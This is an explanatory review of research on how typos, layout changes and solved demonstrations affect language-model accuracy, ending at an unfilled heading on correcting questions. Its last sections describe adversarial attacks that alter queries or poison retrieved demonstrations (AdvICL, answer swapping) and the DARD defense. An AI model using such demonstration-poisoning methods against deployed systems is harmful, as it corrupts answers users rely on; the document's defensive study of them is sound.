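Redundancy can steady an answer only if the model uses it. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) tested whether BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, could use the rest of a sentence to choose between words that become identical when their letters are scrambled, such as "form" and "from". The study concluded that context makes them easy to tell apart. However, the rest of each sentence was unscrambled, so BERT had cleaner context than a message full of typos would provide.

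*Word Form Matters* (2025), by contrast, found that removing the surrounding context made little difference to how closely three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, internally reconstructed scrambled words. The degree of scrambling mattered a great deal. The two results are compatible if context matters mainly when the scrambled letters could fit several words. The letters in "hypertensoin" already identify the word, so a passage about blood pressure may add little.

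### A bound on how far an equivalent prompt can move the output

Redundancy concerns what the text contains. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look instead at how a model processes two prompts with the same meaning. Each layer of the model turns the prompt into hidden states, which are vectors of numbers, and the model predicts the next token from the last one. Let h₀ and h₁ be these states for the two prompts at some layer, and let π(y | h) be the probability of token y. Their bound is:

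$$\left|\log \pi(y\mid h_1)-\log \pi(y\mid h_0)\right| \le \left\|\nabla_h \log \pi(y\mid h_0)\right\|\cdot\left\|h_1-h_0\right\|$$

The left side is the change in the token's log-probability. The first factor on the right is the length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the log-probability changes as the hidden state moves. The second is the distance between the two hidden states. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the states are 3 apart, the log-probability of the right answer can change by at most 0.3. A margin is the difference between two answers' log-probabilities, so it can shift by at most 0.6 if the same limit applies to the wrong answers.

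Liu and Chu derive the bound by first using a first-order Taylor expansion to approximate the log-probability as a linear function of the hidden state near h₀. They then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the change in log-probability to the length of the gradient times the distance between the two hidden states. The inequality always holds, but the Taylor approximation is accurate only when the two hidden states are close together.

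Liu and Chu calculated the bound for 11 older or small models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but the bound still rose. In an image classifier, by contrast, the layers pull pictures of the same class together. Liu and Chu suggest that language models are sensitive because their layers spread equivalent prompts apart. A high bound allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one. Within each model family, models with higher bounds tended to score worse on the ProSA measure of sensitivity, though this is a correlation across a handful of models.

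Liu and Chu also compared how far different modifications move the hidden states, since a larger distance raises the bound. With one to three changes per prompt, keyboard typos usually moved them furthest. Changes to spacing, capital letters and punctuation came next, and replacing words with equivalents moved them least. They attribute the larger effect of typos to the way typos break words into different tokens. Reordering many tokens of the instructions had more effect than reordering a few. It is unclear whether reordering has more effect than swapping in a synonym, because the paper's main text and appendix report opposite results.

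In a further experiment, the researchers copied the hidden state from one prompt into the computation for the other. On Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they copied it a quarter of the way through the model, to 1.06 at the halfway point and to 0.73 at three-quarters. This supports the view that the hidden state plays a causal role in the difference between outputs. However, the larger drop at later layers comes partly from the method itself, since copying the state after the final layer would make the two outputs identical.

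The straight-line assumption is the weak point. Hu and colleagues used a similar approximation halfway through Qwen3-32B to predict which rewrites would cause errors. It ranked a rewrite that caused an error as riskier than one that didn't only 68 percent of the time, which was worse than using the clean margin alone, and it almost never predicted that a margin would cross zero. They caution that the result rules out only their approximation.

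Under the bound, added context would have to lower the gradient and the distance. The bound doesn't show that any given text lowers either, and Liu and Chu didn't test added context. They did find that in most of their models, the prompt template accounted for more of the variation in the output scores than the question did. The text around a question can evidently have a large effect, which could help or harm.

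### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, offer a theory of how sensitivity changes with the number of demonstrations. They assume that a model has learned a finite set of tasks and treats each demonstration as evidence about which one the prompt calls for. Its prediction is a weighted average of the predictions for all the tasks. As demonstrations accumulate, the weight on the right task approaches 1. For N demonstrations and a familiar instruction, their first theorem gives:

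$$\left|M(y\mid z)-p(y\mid x,t^*)\right| \le \beta e^{-\alpha N}+\varepsilon_M$$

M(y | z) is the probability that the model gives answer y after the whole prompt z. p(y | x, t*) is the probability of y given the query x if the right task t* were certain. The rate α is the evidence per demonstration against the competing task hardest to rule out. The constant β covers everything that doesn't grow with N, including the wording of a single instruction, and ε_M is the gap between the real model and ideal inference.

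The choice of demonstrations determines α. In an example from Tong and colleagues, "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so they leave the answer for "USA" ambiguous. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" fit only "name the largest city". The researchers tested the effect on small networks they had trained on simple arithmetic tasks. The average error in identifying the task was 0.3 percent when all 64 demonstrations distinguished the tasks, and 4.8 percent when only about a quarter did.

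A second theorem covers an instruction that the model never saw paired with the task in training, perhaps because of unusual wording. If the prompt uses one such instruction throughout, it reduces the evidence for the right task by a fixed amount, which enough demonstrations can outweigh. Suppose the odds start even, each demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds of the right task, and the unfamiliar instruction subtracts 2. With one demonstration, the instruction lowers the probability of the right task from 73 to 27 percent. With five, the same subtraction lowers it only from 99.3 to 95.3 percent.

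Different errors in different demonstrations are harder to overcome. If each of five demonstrations has its own garbled instruction and each error subtracts 0.8, the log-odds reach only 1, a probability of 73 percent. If each error subtracts more than 1, further demonstrations lower the log-odds. Tong and colleagues therefore guarantee convergence only when the evidence grows faster than the total amount the errors subtract. In their theory, errors in demonstrations can only hurt, so any benefit from perturbed demonstrations would need another explanation.

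The researchers compared consistent and varying errors using Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Each prompt contained between 1 and 50 demonstrations, followed by the same three-digit addition problem, whose answer is 1345. The answers in the demonstrations were always sums, but the signs differed across three sets. The first set used plus signs, the second used multiplication signs, and the third used a multiplication, division or minus sign chosen independently for each demonstration. The researchers recorded the log-probability of each correct digit and how much it changed as the number of demonstrations grew.

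With plus signs, the changes stayed near zero. With a consistent multiplication sign, they were large at first and then faded, and the model's confidence in the right digits recovered. With varying signs, the changes stayed irregular, with large spikes even after many demonstrations, and confidence stayed low. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, showed the same pattern with larger changes.

This agrees with the theory, but it is a narrow test. It measured sensitivity as the change in log-probability as demonstrations were added, and did not test typos in the query. It also used only one problem with one answer. A model that only matched regular patterns in the demonstrations might also become more stable with a consistent symbol but not with varying ones. Tong and colleagues also note that they can't check whether the mismatched symbols were used for addition in the model's training data.

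The term ε_M also limits the theory, because adding demonstrations does not necessarily reduce it. In small networks where the researchers could calculate the ideal prediction, the largest gap in probability between the network's prediction and the ideal one averaged 0.10 with 64 demonstrations when the instruction was close to a familiar one. With the same number of demonstrations, it averaged 0.56 for the most distant instructions, slightly more than with a single demonstration. Nobody can calculate the ideal prediction for a commercial model, so the size of its gap is unknown.

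### From the theory to a typo in a user's question

Tong and colleagues model typos in the instructions, such as "sentimnet" for "sentiment" in a label that accompanies each demonstration. A user's typo usually falls in the query, and their theorems are much less informative about that case because the target p(y | x, t*) uses the query x as the user typed it. Enough demonstrations could make it clear that the clinic wants "Raise" or "Lower" without making it clear what "hyptension" means. Demonstrations should help more when the typo has obscured the task itself, or when they happen to widen the margin for the right answer.

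It is therefore plausible that, for ordinary typos in deployed models, demonstrations widen margins and supporting text shrinks shifts, but neither the bound nor the theorems establish this. A developer could test it by recording margins as well as answers in the four-way trial described earlier. Larger margins on the clean prompts would show that the context had widened them, and a smaller gap between the margins on clean and misspelled prompts would show that it had shrunk the shift. None of these experiments made that comparison.

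## Adding solved examples

The simplest context to add is a few solved examples, or demonstrations, with no errors in the questions or answers. The developer has to decide how many to include, which ones, in what order and in what format. Most of the research varies only the number. Two studies from 2024 found that a single demonstration makes models much less sensitive to changes in the prompt. But in most studies that measured accuracy on damaged questions, the damage lowered accuracy by about as much with demonstrations as without them, or by more, even where the demonstrations raised accuracy.

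### The evidence for a single demonstration

Chatterjee and colleagues developed POSIX, an index of how much the probability of a response changes between versions of a prompt. They computed it for four 7-billion-parameter models, all now old, on MMLU questions with zero to three demonstrations. Each cell below gives the index with zero, one and three demonstrations, and lower values mean the model is less sensitive to prompt changes.

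| Model | Spelling errors | Layout changes | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.083, 0.026, 0.028 | 1.120, 0.513, 0.554 | 0.160, 0.035, 0.039 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.082, 0.048, 0.051 | 0.809, 0.357, 0.249 | 0.135, 0.064, 0.068 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.065, 0.042, 0.043 | 1.222, 0.200, 0.230 | 0.108, 0.046, 0.047 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.105, 0.087, 0.088 | 1.464, 1.387, 1.101 | 0.126, 0.085, 0.086 |

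One demonstration lowered the index in every row and column. For layout changes, it cut the index by more than half in three of the models but by only 5 percent in Mistral 7B Instruct. The second and third demonstrations brought almost no further improvement, except that the two models tuned for chat and instructions became somewhat less sensitive to layout changes.

Part of this improvement may come from how POSIX is calculated. The models generated five tokens for questions whose answer is a single letter, and POSIX averages over all five. A demonstration shows the model what usually follows the letter, so the other four tokens could become easy to predict under every version of the prompt. Suppose that, without a demonstration, a typo lowers the log-probability of the letter by 0.4 and of each other token by 0.1. If adding a demonstration removes only the effect on the other four tokens,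 POSIX falls from 0.16 to 0.08, although the letter is as sensitive to the typo as before.

In ProSA, Zhuo and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring whether each answer is right. They tested four Qwen1.5 models, with 7 to 110 billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The prompts contained zero, one, three, five or seven solved examples, and each longer set began with the examples from the shorter ones so that changing examples would not distort the comparison. They used 12 versions of the prompt for every question. Some were plain, and others gave the model a role, encouraged it or specified the answer format.

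Adding solved examples reduced sensitivity in all four models, and the first example had the largest effect. On ARC-Challenge, sensitivity fell noticeably even though accuracy hardly rose, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the drop. Additional examples helped the larger models more. On CommonsenseQA, all four models were about equally sensitive without examples, but the larger ones became less sensitive than the smaller ones as the number of examples grew. Zhuo and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test a dozen or more.

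These results concern the text around the question. None of the 12 versions contained a misspelled word, so the experiment didn't test whether demonstrations help with typos. Demonstrations also don't remove all sensitivity to the prompt on hard problems. In the same study, every prompt for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, contained four demonstrations, and all the models were still somewhat sensitive to the wording around the problem.

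### More right answers, but a similar drop

In October 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 models with zero, one, three or five solved examples and realistic typos in up to 70 percent of the words. The tasks covered logical inference, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and translation, in up to 12 languages.

The Gemma and Qwen models became more accurate as demonstrations were added, up to three. The accuracy gap between clean and misspelled inputs stayed almost the same regardless of the number of demonstrations. The OLMo models did not improve and sometimes got worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the OLMo models' mostly English training, since demonstrations in a language that a model handles poorly may confuse it.

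The study's main experiments all used three demonstrations, so they also show how much typos lower scores when the prompt includes demonstrations. With typos in 10 percent of the words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9 percent of its average score and the largest lost 3.7 percent. On multilingual mathematics problems, typos in 40 percent of the words cut the Gemma models' average score from about 48 to 33. Three demonstrations evidently don't prevent large losses when a model has to reason through several steps and the question contains many typos.

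An older study, *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model* (Zhuo, Li and colleagues, 2023), used many more demonstrations. It tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on GeoQuery, a set of questions about United States geography. Codex had to turn each question into a database query, and an answer counted as right if the query returned the right result. The team, which is not the one behind ProSA, chose the demonstrations at random.

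They perturbed each question in seven ways: putting typos in two words, deleting two words, swapping two words, replacing two words with synonyms, inserting two words, paraphrasing the whole question with a commercial tool, and adding a string of pointless phrases such as "who is who" at the end. For each kind of change, human experts picked the best of the ten candidates most similar to the original. The table gives accuracy in percent and drops in points. The averages cover all seven perturbations.

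| Demonstrations | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under perturbation | Average drop | Drop from typos | Drop from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.1 | 41.4 | 15.7 | 3.3 | 25.3 |
| 5 | 66.5 | 53.4 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 22.0 |
| 10 | 74.4 | 56.8 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 19.2 | 1.7 | 30.2 |
| 30 | 81.9 | 62.6 | 19.3 | 0.6 | 31.3 |
| 50 | 84.6 | 66.6 | 18.0 | 2.2 | 27.4 |

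Accuracy under perturbation rose by 25 points between zero and 50 demonstrations, which is an excellent result for someone who only wants more right answers. But the model didn't become less sensitive. The average drop in accuracy was smallest with five demonstrations, grew until there were 20, and then stayed at about 18 or 19 points. On a second dataset, Scholar, which contains questions about academic papers, going from three to ten demonstrations raised average accuracy under perturbation from 7.7 to 25.4 percent, but the drop also grew from 6.6 to 15.0 points.

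Zhuo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that demonstrations make Codex more robust, because the share of initially right answers that stayed right after perturbation rose from 75.7 percent with five demonstrations to 83.2 percent with 50. This share can rise even as the drop in accuracy grows, since a model that starts with more right answers has more to lose. The reported figures are also inconsistent. If Codex answered 84.6 percent of the clean questions correctly with 50 demonstrations, and 83.2 percent of those answers stayed right, it must have answered at least 70.4 percent of the perturbed questions correctly, but the reported average is 66.6 percent. The same problem appears at every number of demonstrations from ten upward. Unless the researchers calculated the two figures on different questions, one of them is wrong, so the rising share is weak evidence.

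The experiment also doesn't show how well demonstrations would hold up against a determined attacker. The candidates were selected for their similarity to the original question, not for how much they hurt performance, and no one searched for new perturbations after adding the demonstrations.

### Recent models sometimes get worse

Romanou and colleagues ran their Brittlebench perturbations on six open models with and without demonstrations. The arrows in the table below show the change from adding demonstrations. All figures are averages over the same six multiple-choice benchmarks as before, and the last column shows the drop from adding five quotation marks at each end of the text.

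| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under typos (%) | Typo drop (points) | Quotation-mark drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 → 77.88 | 73.99 → 59.62 | 7.54 → 18.26 | 4.64 → 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 → 76.72 | 70.00 → 67.88 | 8.50 → 8.84 | 16.47 → 27.34 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 → 75.01 | 66.44 → 65.99 | 9.27 → 9.02 | 7.17 → 6.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 → 67.70 | 58.92 → 61.55 | 7.49 → 6.15 | 6.65 → 4.17 |
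| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 → 63.39 | 57.59 → 57.54 | 7.08 → 5.85 | 10.51 → 16.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 → 33.13 | 34.16 → 27.27 | 9.32 → 5.86 | 21.61 → 22.46 |

Demonstrations reduced the accuracy lost to typos in all three Llama models, but only Llama 3.3 70B clearly benefited. Its accuracy rose by 2.63 points on misspelled questions and also rose on clean ones. Llama 3.1 70B answered about as many misspelled questions correctly as before. The loss shrank most in Llama 3.1 8B, but that was because its clean accuracy fell by more than 10 points, and it answered fewer misspelled questions correctly than it did without demonstrations.

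The results for missing function words, such as "the" and "of", look similar. The drop shrank in all six models, but only Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-4B got more of these questions right with demonstrations.

Padding often did more harm when the prompt contained demonstrations. Quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 27.34 points, the largest average drop from padding on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Line breaks at both ends of the text lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 3.29 points without demonstrations and 20.32 with them. Adding a persona lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 5.31 points without demonstrations and 14.74 with them.

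Demonstrations made model rankings more stable. With demonstrations, the rank correlation (where 1 means that a perturbation leaves the order of the models unchanged) rose from 0.82 to 0.95 under typos and from 0.67 to 0.74 under quotation marks. A stable ranking helps someone choose a model, but the order can stay the same while every model loses more points. Even with demonstrations, the mildest perturbations changed the order in about half of the tasks.

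Some of the harm may come from conflicting answer formats. Romanou and colleagues instructed the models to put their chosen letter inside a special tag, and the scoring program read only what was in the tag. If the demonstrations ended in a bare letter, as is common in benchmark prompts, they would have taught the models to give answers the program couldn't read. This is only a guess, because the paper doesn't state the number of demonstrations or how their answers looked, but it would help explain why accuracy on clean text fell in five of the six models. The scores also seem to reflect more than comprehension, since Qwen3-32B with demonstrations did better on text with merged words (79.30 percent) than on clean text (77.88 percent).

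The study also ran each prompt only once, and it tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 only without demonstrations. Its results therefore do not show how demonstrations affect the strongest commercial models, and they are a reason to test demonstrations on a new model before relying on them.

### Which demonstrations to choose

Zhuo and colleagues also compared ways of choosing demonstrations for Codex, using 50 for GeoQuery and ten for Scholar. The most successful method was designed to choose varied questions. It represented each available question by its words, giving rarer words more weight, and grouped similar questions into as many clusters as there were demonstrations in the prompt. It then took the question nearest the center of each cluster. The least successful method picked the questions that were most predictable to GPT-2, a small language model.

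| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under perturbation (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, random | 74.2 | 66.6 | 7.6 |
| GeoQuery, varied | 85.6 | 77.7 | 7.9 |
| GeoQuery, predictable | 70.8 | 45.7 | 25.1 |
| Scholar, random | 36.9 | 25.4 | 11.6 |
| Scholar, varied | 43.0 | 31.4 | 11.5 |
| Scholar, predictable | 34.9 | 7.5 | 27.4 |

Varied demonstrations raised accuracy on clean and perturbed questions by about the same amount, so the gap between the two hardly changed. Predictable demonstrations seriously hurt accuracy on perturbed questions, which testing only on clean questions would not have revealed. On GeoQuery, accuracy with predictable demonstrations was only 3.4 points lower than with random ones on clean questions, but 20.9 points lower on perturbed questions.

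Across the seven methods tested, the example sets with the widest vocabulary tended to give the best results. The researchers infer that a wider vocabulary makes the model more robust, but this is a correlation across seven sets. Varied questions may also cover more kinds of database query, which would help regardless of their wording.

The size of the advantage is uncertain too. The random row for GeoQuery comes from a separate run from the earlier experiment with 50 random demonstrations, where clean accuracy was 84.6 percent, only one point below the varied set. Two random choices of examples can therefore differ by ten points, so if a developer compares one varied set with one random set, the difference may be due to chance. The average accuracy under perturbation is 66.58 percent in both random runs even though their clean accuracy differs, so one table may repeat a figure from the other.

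All these sets were fixed, so every query got the same demonstrations. Software can instead search a library for solved examples that resemble the current query. In the earlier research that Chatterjee and colleagues review, similar examples usually gave the best accuracy, though varied ones sometimes did better. But searching could make the model less robust, because a typo in the query could bring back different examples and so change much more of the prompt than one letter. A fixed set avoids this and is easier to test.

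### Order and format

The order of the demonstrations also affects a model's output, according to the same review. None of the experiments above varied the order, so they don't show whether some orders make a model less sensitive to typos than others. Three demonstrations have only six possible orders, so a developer can run the trial with several of them. If the score on perturbed inputs depends heavily on the order, a gain from one order is weak evidence that the demonstrations themselves helped.

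There is stronger reason to care about format. The example answers should exactly match the answers the software accepts. If the clinic's program expects "Raise" or "Lower", every demonstration should end with one of those words and nothing else. If it expects a tag, the demonstrations should include the tag. The questions should have the same labels and spacing as the real query, because a model that continues a pattern may respond differently when the last item breaks it. This might be why padding hurt some models more when the prompt included demonstrations, although Romanou and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

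The set should also include both possible answers. Three examples that all end in "Raise" could suggest that it is the usual answer, and they would give the model little guidance on drugs meant to lower something.

### Do demonstrations fix the format but not the words?

Demonstrations may show the model what the task is and how to answer without helping it read misspelled words. This would reconcile the findings, because demonstrations would then protect against changes to the instructions and layout but not against typos. None of the studies tested this idea directly, but its predictions can be compared with their results.

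The idea fits the results of two studies. ProSA changed the text around the question and found that demonstrations reduced sensitivity. Zhao and colleagues damaged the question itself and found that performance dropped by the same amount with or without demonstrations. Hua and colleagues' work on scoring supports the idea indirectly, because demonstrations that set the answer format would prevent some of the scoring errors they found.

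Other results don't fit this pattern. In the POSIX experiment, one demonstration lowered Llama 2 7B's sensitivity to spelling errors by 69 percent, but to layout changes by only 54 percent. It hardly affected Mistral 7B Instruct's sensitivity to layout. Padding with quotation marks changes the layout and leaves every word intact, yet demonstrations made the resulting performance drop larger in four of the six Brittlebench models.

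The Codex results also contradict the idea. When the number of demonstrations rose from five to 30, the drop in score from typos shrank from 3.3 points to 0.6, but the drop from rewriting grew from 22.0 points to 31.3. Most of the GeoQuery scores are multiples of 1/182, which suggests a test set of 182 questions. If so, the typo drop fell from about six questions to one, which may be chance. The rewriting drop grew by about 17 questions, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

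The growth makes sense if demonstrations help most with queries that resemble them. The demonstrations and the clean test questions came from the same dataset and probably shared much of their wording. A question with two typos keeps most of its original wording, while a rewritten one may keep little. Between five and 30 demonstrations, accuracy rose by 18 points on questions with typos, by 15 on clean questions and by only 6 on rewritten ones. This explanation is also an inference, and it doesn't explain the POSIX results, in which adding a demonstration made every model less sensitive to paraphrasing.

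Wider margins could explain more of the evidence. In ProSA, models that were more confident in the right answer were also less sensitive to the prompt. If demonstrations widen margins, fewer answers will flip when the instructions change. Accuracy under typos can also rise even if the drop caused by typos doesn't shrink, as in the earlier example with ten questions. This explanation would fit both ProSA and the study by Zhao and colleagues without giving format a special role, but neither recorded margins under typos, which would be needed to confirm it.

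The original idea is therefore at best half right. There is good evidence that demonstrations can make models less sensitive to changes in the wording around a question, at least in older open models. They don't reliably protect against every change of layout. They may sometimes help with typos, but the studies don't consistently show both a smaller drop in accuracy from typos and higher accuracy on misspelled questions.

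### What to try first

A developer can reasonably start by testing one solved example and then three. The evidence for using more comes mainly from Codex and a specialized task in which the model had to learn to query a particular database. A developer with a similar task could try ten or more. For short answers and multiple-choice questions, most of the benefit should come from the first few examples, and each additional one makes every request longer and more expensive.

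The solved examples should come from real queries outside the test set, vary in wording and subject, and use the exact answer format. For the clinic, separate examples could cover thyroid hormone, blood sugar and cholesterol, with both "Raise" and "Lower" among the answers. The developer can then run the four-way trial described earlier.

Demonstrations are worth keeping if they raise accuracy on perturbed inputs by more than chance would explain without lowering accuracy on clean inputs, even if the drop between the two is unchanged. If going from one demonstration to three doesn't raise accuracy on perturbed inputs, there is little reason to try five.

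If clean accuracy falls, the developer should first count the answers that the program couldn't read, because a format mismatch is easy to correct. If accuracy is still lower after that correction, the developer should remove the demonstrations, no matter how much they reduce the drop caused by perturbations. The developer should also remove them if they make a common perturbation much more harmful. For example, a gain of two points under typos would not justify a loss of ten when users paste in extra line breaks.

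When the remaining errors come from ambiguous words like "hyptension", the developer should look for the missing information about the patient instead of adjusting the solved examples further.

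## Adding examples with errors and warnings about errors

Clean demonstrations show a model the task and the answer format, but they lack the errors found in users' questions. A developer can put errors into the demonstrations or tell the model to expect errors in the query. Published tests provide some evidence that demonstrations with errors help when the query contains the same kind of error. For ordinary typos, the evidence favors having a model correct the question before answering it.

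### A prompt with deliberate errors

For the clinic, a short prompt of this type could read:

> Answer with one word, "Raise" or "Lower". The question may contain typing errors, so work out what the writer meant.
>
> The patient has hypothyrodism. Should the drug raise or lower thyroid hormone? Raise
>
> The pateint has type 2 diabetes. Should the drug riase or lower blood sugar? Lower
>
> The patient has hypertensoin. Should the drug raise or lower blood pressure?

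The second sentence is a warning, and the two solved questions are perturbed demonstrations. A developer can use either one alone. The answers contain no errors, because the model will copy their form and the clinic's software has to read its output.

Perturbed demonstrations resemble adversarial training, a form of fine-tuning. The developer attacks the model, updates its weights so that it answers the damaged inputs correctly, and repeats the process on the updated model. A prompt with perturbed demonstrations also pairs damaged inputs with the right answers, but it holds only a handful of examples, while training can use many thousands. Training also directly penalizes wrong answers to damaged inputs, whereas nothing in a prompt ensures that the model will learn to ignore the errors.

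The theory of Tong and colleagues gives no reason to expect a benefit from demonstrations with errors, but the Codex results do. In those results, demonstrations seemed to help most with queries that resembled them, and a query with errors resembles a demonstration with errors more than a clean one. If this is right, the benefit should be largest for the kinds of error that appear in the demonstrations, and performance on clean queries might even fall slightly.

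### Damaging some or all of the demonstrations

*Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust* (Zheng and Saparov, 2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, and two Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K and from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Each demonstration included a worked solution and the answer.

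They changed questions in four ways. They added typos by swapping two adjacent characters in about one token out of ten. They replaced about one noun or verb in five with a synonym from a dictionary database, whether or not it suited the sentence, which gave results like "She eats three repasts per day". They added repetition by inserting a second copy of a sentence. In the change called "shortcut", they included the first step of the solution in the question.

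When the prompt had either no demonstrations or one clean demonstration, synonyms lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K the most, by 9.7 to 12.2 points depending on the style of prompt. Repetition lowered it by 4.6 to 6.2 points and typos by 3.4 to 4.4.

In the main experiment, every prompt contained eight demonstrations, and 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 of them had the same kind of change as the query. For synonyms, repetition and shortcuts, accuracy tended to rise with the number of changed demonstrations, except for Llama 2 13B with shortcuts. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on GSM8K, changing all eight demonstrations instead of none raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average, with individual gains of 1.1 to 11.4 points.

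That average covers six comparisons, one for each pairing of three kinds of change with two styles of worked solution. One comparison accounts for more than half of the total gain, and the other five gained about 2 points each. By the earlier rule of thumb, a test with 1,000 questions could not distinguish a gain of 2 points from chance. But most of the comparisons moved in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real but small effect.

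Typos were the exception, as adding more misspelled demonstrations did not improve accuracy on misspelled questions. Zheng and Saparov suspect that the models had already seen so many typos in training that a few more made no difference. They suggest using perturbed demonstrations for mathematics problems copied from online forums, which may contain typos and leftover formatting code. However, their results do not support this for typos, and they did not test formatting code.

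Perturbed demonstrations never outscored a prompt that had no demonstrations and told the model to think step by step by more than 4.8 points. They reached that lead when synonyms replaced words in the query and in all eight examples. A developer who compared perturbed demonstrations only with clean ones could therefore miss that a prompt without demonstrations would do about as well.

The main results do not show how perturbed demonstrations affect clean questions, or whether examples with one kind of change help with another. Zheng and Saparov used a single random seed for all the perturbations, so part of the gain could depend on the particular errors it produced. The three models are also several generations old now.

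Models given perturbed questions were also more likely to write sentences with errors, such as "Janet lay 16 eggs per day", even when they solved the questions. Such errors hardly matter when the answer is one word, but they could matter in letters to patients or program code. For those uses, a developer should check whether perturbed demonstrations make the problem worse.

### Retrieving examples that an attacker has damaged

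Eight fixed demonstrations can contain only a few errors, but software that retrieves examples similar to each query can draw on a library of thousands of solved examples. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, measured how well such retrieval withstands attacks, then added attacked examples to the library as a defense.

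The researchers ran most of their tests on Llama 2 7B with six classification tasks. Three were about whether a text is positive or negative, two about whether a statement follows from a passage, and one about what type of answer a question calls for. In the setting reported here, each prompt had eight demonstrations, which were either drawn at random or chosen with one of three search methods: BM25, which matches words, and SBERT and Instructor, which compare numerical representations of meaning.

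Three of the attacks changed the query. TextBugger introduces typos and replaces important words, TextFooler substitutes words with similar meanings, and BERT-Attack uses the language model BERT to suggest replacements. Other attacks changed the demonstrations instead. AdvICL alters words in the demonstrations' questions. Another attack replaces right answers with wrong ones, and a stricter version does so while keeping the overall mix of answers the same.

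The table shows attack success rates averaged over the six tasks. The query column also averages over the three query attacks. Yu and colleagues calculate each rate as the fall in accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Choice of demonstrations | Clean accuracy (%) | Query attacked (%) | Example questions altered (%) | Example answers swapped (%) | Answers swapped, same mix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
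| Random | 79.90 | 58.98 | 24.13 | 88.78 | 59.84 |
| BM25 | 81.36 | 54.85 | 27.68 | 90.59 | 53.02 |
| SBERT | 83.17 | 54.94 | 31.49 | 91.22 | 54.55 |
| Instructor | 82.57 | 54.11 | 31.25 | 88.87 | 56.42 |

Retrieval made attacks on the query 4 to 5 points less successful, but attacks on the wording of the examples 4 to 7 points more successful. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model relies more heavily on examples that resemble the query, which helps when the examples are sound but makes flawed ones more harmful. Retrieval also didn't always protect the query. On RTE, one of the two tasks about whether a statement follows from a passage, SBERT retrieval raised TextFooler's success rate from 75.62 to 83.01 percent.

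Swapping the answers did far more damage than altering the questions. This is the best reason to keep the answers in perturbed demonstrations correct, and to check them if a program produces the demonstrations. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced AdvICL, calls for safe ways to store, retrieve and verify demonstrations.

Their defense, DARD, works in four steps:

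1. For each test question, the search method finds the eight most similar training examples.
2. The three query attacks try to make the model answer these training examples wrongly.
3. The successful attacks go into the library with the right answers, next to the original examples.
4. When a query arrives, the software retrieves eight demonstrations from the enlarged library, using at most one version of each example.

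Without the limit in the last step, most of the retrieved demonstrations were variants of the same example, and both accuracy and robustness were lower.

Yu and colleagues tested DARD only on RTE. Their headline figure is a 15-point reduction in the attack success rate, but it compares DARD using SBERT with an undefended system using BM25. The next table uses the paper's detailed results to compare each search method with and without DARD. The arrows show the change from adding DARD, and the last two columns average the three query attacks.

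| Search method | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 71.48 → 74.39 | 74.08 → 63.01 | 18.5 → 27.5 |
| SBERT | 72.20 → 74.16 | 88.21 → 58.53 | 8.5 → 30.7 |
| Instructor | 73.29 → 71.38 | 82.47 → 71.70 | 12.8 → 20.2 |

DARD looks better on this comparison than in the headline result, with reductions of 11, 30 and 11 points. Clean accuracy rose with two search methods and fell by about 2 points with Instructor. RTE has only 277 test questions, so changes of 2 or 3 points in clean accuracy may be due to chance, but the gain under attack with SBERT is too large to be explained that way.

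DARD reduced the damage from a determined attacker, but the defended model still answered at most 31 percent of the attacked questions correctly. Random guessing would have done better, since each answer is either true or false. Most of the attacked questions were still answerable, since people who judged 100 of them for each attack got between 82 and 87 percent right.

Adversarial training on the same task gave 77.22 percent accuracy on clean questions and 30.5 percent under attack. DARD with SBERT matched the accuracy under attack without changing any weights, but its accuracy on clean questions was 3 points lower.

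The experiment used the same three attacks to create the added examples and to test the result, so it can't show whether DARD helps against a new attack. It also started from the training examples closest to the test questions, but a developer doesn't know future queries and would have to attack the whole library. The paper's counts are doubtful too, because it lists 872 test questions for RTE in one place and 277 in another.

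DARD was also tested only against attacks on the query. Anyone who can write to the library could still alter its examples, and the first table suggests that retrieval makes such changes somewhat more effective. DARD's results cover only Llama 2 7B, although the query attacks also worked on other models of the time, including Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

### Correcting the question before answering it

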